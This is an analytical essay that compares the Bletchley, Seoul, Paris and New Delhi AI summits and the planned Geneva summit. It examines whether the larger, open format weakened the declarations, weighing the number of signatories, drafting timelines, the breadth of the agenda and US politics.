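Laura Caroli of CSIS thought the size of France's summit had made it "much more difficult" to reach a consensus but had helped France attract investment. Britain had capped its Bletchley meeting at 100 people from 30 countries, she wrote, while France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Her figures for Bletchley are slightly off, since about 150 people came and 28 countries signed the declaration, but the French summit was still much larger.

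Caroli gave the argument only a sentence, but it can be made more strongly. A government that takes part in drafting can object to any sentence, and the quickest way to meet an objection is to make the sentence vaguer. Twenty-eight countries and the EU form 406 pairs of parties that might disagree, while 100 countries form 4,950. A large audience adds to the problem, because leaders speaking in front of cameras and company heads have little reason to compromise. If this is right, the refusals and the vague wording in Paris both followed from the format, and any host that invites a hundred countries should expect the same.

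However, the argument doesn't distinguish between having more guests and having more governments at the negotiating table. Most of the extra people in Paris came from companies, universities and campaign groups. They could take up leaders' time, but they had no vote on the wording, which only governments could block.

The number of separate negotiating parties also grew less than it seems. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 27 are EU members, and the Commission negotiated for them as a group. With the other 31 countries, that makes about 32 parties, compared with at most 29 at Bletchley. The true number for Paris is higher, because some governments, including the British, discussed the text and then refused to sign it. Even so, the drafters probably faced far fewer than 4,950 possible disagreements.

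### Four measures of depth

The claim that the open format made the negotiation shallower is hard to check without a definition of "shallow". Here a negotiation counts as deep if governments spend many hours discussing the issues with one another, the text is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a signatory is complying, the commitments have a date or somebody responsible, and someone follows them up. A negotiation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, officials could argue for weeks and still publish a vague text.

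| Measure | Bletchley | Source | Paris | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that governments spent on the main text | Unknown | None | Total unknown; EU officials discussed drafts at three meetings | Council of the European Union |
| Discussion at the summit itself | Roundtables on day one, further meetings on day two | UK government | Speeches at the leaders' session | European Commission recordings |
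| Specific dangers in the main text | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology | Bletchley Declaration | Information integrity | AI Action Summit |
| Commitments with somebody responsible | Science report, led by Yoshua Bengio; model testing, by some governments and companies | UK government | Public-interest AI platform, by its founding members; energy observatory, with the International Energy Agency | AI Action Summit |
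| Commitments with a date | Science report, due before the next summit | Computer Weekly | None | AI Action Summit |
| Planned follow-up | Unfinished proposals passed on to the Korean and French summits | UK government | General intention to follow up at later AI meetings | AI Action Summit |

The biggest gap is in the first row, which also comes closest to what most people would mean by a shallow negotiation. The little evidence available doesn't favour Bletchley. Matt Clifford had about ten weeks to prepare the whole British summit, whereas the French contact group on governance met for seven months and the Commission was already planning to endorse a Paris text in November 2024. Governments may well have spent more time on the Paris statement than on the Bletchley one and still produced a less precise text.

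The Bletchley roundtables were better discussions than anything in the leaders' session at the Grand Palais, but they produced a list of ideas, not the declaration that came out the same day. According to the UK government, several participants thought that the companies' voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users, with measurements that others could reproduce. The participants agreed to return to such proposals in South Korea and France, but the Paris signatories adopted neither the legal basis nor the standards.

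The Paris text is less precise about safety than the Bletchley text. The Future of Life Institute found it so vague that it urged countries not to sign. But the Paris text is more precise about energy, which had no roundtable of its own at Bletchley.

Paris also compares well with Bletchley on funding. At the Bletchley summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Current AI started in Paris with $400 million. Both initiatives had named partners and a budget, unlike the main text of either summit.

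The record on follow-up is mixed. Bengio's report has appeared in two full editions since Bletchley. The clearest result from Paris is the Global Dialogue on AI governance, which the signatories had promised to start under the UN. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Paris deserves only a little of the credit, because the signatories were repeating an older promise. Soon after the summit, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask to end the whole series because Paris had produced so few tangible results. They preferred to work through the UN and the Global Partnership on AI.

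### The wording was ready before the guests arrived

The Council of the European Union recorded that EU governments had approved the Paris statement before the forum opened, so the negotiation did not take place in front of the company heads, campaigners and journalists there. This rules out one version of the claim, that their presence made the negotiation shallow.

At Bletchley, too, officials must have settled most of the declaration beforehand, since they could not have drafted a text for 28 countries in a morning. The countries agreed to it on 1 November, the day before Rishi Sunak met his small group of leaders. The privacy of the country house helped people speak frankly about the risks, but it can't have had much effect on the declaration.

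The size of the summit could still matter indirectly, because a host who has invited a hundred countries and the world's press may draft cautiously to avoid a public failure. But the Paris hosts kept the wording that the Americans reportedly objected to. If they had wanted unanimity above all, they would probably have dropped some of it.

The remaining part of the claim concerns how many governments the drafters had to satisfy and how much time and attention the host gave to the task.

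### Washington, the agenda and the investors

Donald Trump's return to office is the most obvious alternative explanation, and it accounts well for why the United States did not sign. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Trump administration rejected much of the same approach within weeks of taking office, regardless of how many guests were in Paris. The change may also have influenced Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit.

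But the new American administration explains the refusals to sign much better than it explains the vagueness of the declaration. The drafting began before Trump took office, and if the drafters had later weakened the text to please his administration, they would hardly have kept the words it disliked most. Comments from the Biden administration could also have shaped the text, but its officials had supported the much more specific Bletchley Declaration.

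The wider agenda is a better explanation for the wording. The Council of the European Union noted before the summit that its scope would be broader than that of the two previous meetings, with the same five topics as the contact groups. The statement covers all five, plus energy and development, in about 800 words. One short paragraph includes both safety and a tribute to the earlier summits. Even a group of only five governments would have struggled to be much more exact on so many subjects at that length.

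This explanation overlaps with the one about format. France invited trade unions, artists and development experts because it wanted to discuss work, culture and development, and once they were involved it could hardly leave those subjects out of the statement. Openness therefore probably made the statement somewhat less precise by widening the agenda. But a host can invite a hundred countries to discuss one subject. UN climate conferences bring together almost 200 governments and produce long, detailed decisions, although officials there negotiate for two weeks and also meet between conferences.

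France's commercial aims are the third possibility. A government that wants to announce €109 billion of investment has less need of a precise statement and may not want a tense argument about risk in the same week. The French follow-up supports this reading. In the Council of the European Union's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), France told the other member states in May 2025 that the summit had been a diplomatic success, and an economic one thanks to the business day. It asked for regular reports on only one result, the EU's InvestAI programme, and its note does not mention the summit statement, the observatories or the public-interest platform.

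This note was for ministers responsible for transport, telecommunications and energy, so its focus on investment is not surprising. The French government had also supported months of work on public-interest AI and the environment, which it didn't need to do to attract data centres. Commercial aims therefore seem to explain what France did after the summit better than they explain what its officials wrote before it.

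None of this rules out Caroli's explanation. Comparing only Bletchley and Paris cannot separate the causes, because the host, the American president, the subject and the size all changed between them. The next summit is a useful comparison because it was at least as large as Paris and had the same American administration.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India opened its AI Impact Summit on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The organisers added a sixth day to the planned five because of demand for the exhibition, which had more than 300 exhibitors. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports more than 500,000 visitors. It is a round number from a weak source, but even a tenth of it would be far more than came to the Grand Palais. Most of these visitors must have come for the exhibition or the talks, so the fairest comparison is with the whole of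 AI Action Week.

India combined a huge public event with a restricted meeting of leaders, as France had done on a smaller scale. Delegations from over 100 countries attended, including more than 20 heads of state and about 60 ministers. Seven working groups had prepared the summit's results, much as the five contact groups had for Paris. The leaders held their plenary on 19 February, when the organisers closed the venue to the public. Company heads met government leaders at a separate roundtable that evening.

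Far more governments endorsed the result. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Every G7 member endorsed the declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

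Press reports give lower totals because countries joined over several days. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) then reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91.

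| Text | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
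| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Size alone can't explain why the Paris hosts failed to get the Americans and the British to sign. If the 27 EU members count as one party, the number of parties doubled from about 32 in Paris to about 64 in New Delhi, yet all the major AI powers agreed to the New Delhi text. China did not sign in Seoul, where the meetings were compact. Across the five texts, the major powers were no less likely to sign when the group was larger.

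### What the New Delhi signatories agreed

The declaration has seven short sections, one for each summit theme, on subjects such as access to computing power, scientific research, workers' skills and energy efficiency. Each section introduces one or two projects. For example, the Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources.

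The signatories promise very little about any of the projects. They "take note" of projects six times. The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, three of them alongside "non-binding", while the Paris statement uses it once. No project has a deadline or a named government or organisation in charge. The Paris statement at least mentions the International Energy Agency and the UN.

The text covers safety in even less detail than the one from Paris. One of the working groups had dealt with "safe and trusted AI", but the section in the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI", and neither "safety" nor "risk" appears anywhere in the document. The signatories say it is important to better understand "potential security aspects" but don't say what these are, so officials get no guidance on what to test for.

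New Delhi was therefore shallower than Paris, judged by precision and by commitments with a date or an owner, and Paris had been shallower than Bletchley on safety. Fortune described a week that was strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", and said that it left mixed feelings among people who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance. The content shrank as the number of signatories rose, which fits quite well with the claim that the open format made the negotiation shallower.

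The New Delhi declaration may be vague because the hosts wanted the United States to sign, rather than because they wanted ninety signatories. "Inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris, do not appear in the text, and the signatories promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, took the signing as a sign of a worldwide shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, which is close to what JD Vance had asked for in Paris.

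The two readings are hard to separate because it is not known which government asked for which wording, but the second explains more of the detail. One reluctant great power can weaken a text as much as many cooperative governments can. Thirty additional small and medium-sized countries had no obvious reason to object to "inclusive" or "sustainable", and many of them would have gained from firm promises of computing power and training.

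The dates again show that the wording did not depend on the event. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates from 15 January, five weeks before the leaders' plenary at the AI Impact Summit. The Commission had told the member states of its plans for Paris twelve weeks before that summit. On 10 February, EU officials received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final text almost word for word. The hosts corrected a few slips and added the list of endorsers.

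EU governments therefore had less than half the time they had before Paris, which suggests that the negotiation was also shallower in terms of time, at least in Brussels. Other governments may have seen drafts earlier. Most people expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on Saturday. The wording had not changed in eleven days, so the hosts were probably waiting for signatures.

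### What a large summit is good for

The number of governments matters apart from its effect on the wording. AI affects people in every country, and the 28 governments at Bletchley could not speak for the rest, or for the unions that had protested at being left out. A vague text with 90 signatures at least shows governments such as those of Bangladesh and Guatemala that they have a place in later discussions, which a more exact text from London does not.

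Attendance adds little legitimacy if the guests have no influence, and most guests in Paris had none over the statement. They had more influence over the projects, which unions and campaign groups had helped to plan. A small meeting between governments and frontier AI developers would not have needed help from these groups.

Some projects also need many partners to be worth starting. A network that observes AI's effects on jobs is of little use if it covers only four rich countries, and shared data for languages that few companies support has to come from places where people speak them. A host can assemble a group like the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI more easily when ministers, companies and research bodies are in the same city.

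The most specific results at both summits, the plan for model testing at Bletchley and Current AI in Paris, came from smaller groups. Small negotiations can take place within a large summit, and the governments with the most to contribute will often prefer them.

Paris lacked a small group assigned to work on safety. Such a group could have discussed the companies' new safety frameworks or the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul. The Élysée did hold closed meetings that week, but they were for investors and European companies. France could have kept its forum, cultural weekend and business day and still asked a dozen governments to spend an afternoon on thresholds. The subjects France chose are therefore a more likely reason for the gap than whom it invited.

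The open format probably did get in the way in one respect, because public events took up time that leaders could have used for private discussion. Leaders have only a day or two at a summit, and in Paris they spent it on speeches, a dinner, and meetings that were often about trade or Ukraine. Sunak had less of this problem because his summit included little besides private discussion.

### The format planned for Geneva

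Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo (2026) reports that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced the choice of Geneva while in New Delhi and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism". The United Arab Emirates will follow as host in 2028.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a high-level meeting at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition and conference centre, for governments, international organisations, researchers, companies and civil society. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In the months before, a series of events called "Road to Geneva" will include consultations open to all these groups. The French preparations also began well ahead of the summit and used a similar name for their events.

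Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, oversees coordination of the 2027 Geneva summit as the delegate of the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The council wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but the document does not mention a declaration.

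The Swiss have mixed aims, as the French did. Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, said in July that Switzerland wanted everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI. In September he told a business audience in Bern that the main goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He expected companies and researchers to handle innovation and the state to build trust through international cooperation.

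Some Swiss advisers would prefer not to compete on size. Contributors to ICT4Peace's consultation, *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), thought Switzerland's advantage lay "not in scale, but in trusted convening". They pointed to its neutrality and stability, and wanted the summit to produce practical tools that people would still use afterwards. But Geneva will have a wider programme too, since digitalswitzerland, an official partner of the summit, announces its own "major global side event" in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

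The official announcements of August 2026 do not specify the number of participants or whether leaders will have a closed session. If the hosts want a joint text, the timetable will be an early sign of how seriously governments intend to negotiate it. EU member states would hear of the plans by the end of March 2027 if they were given as much notice as before Paris, but not until the middle of May if they were given only as much as before New Delhi.
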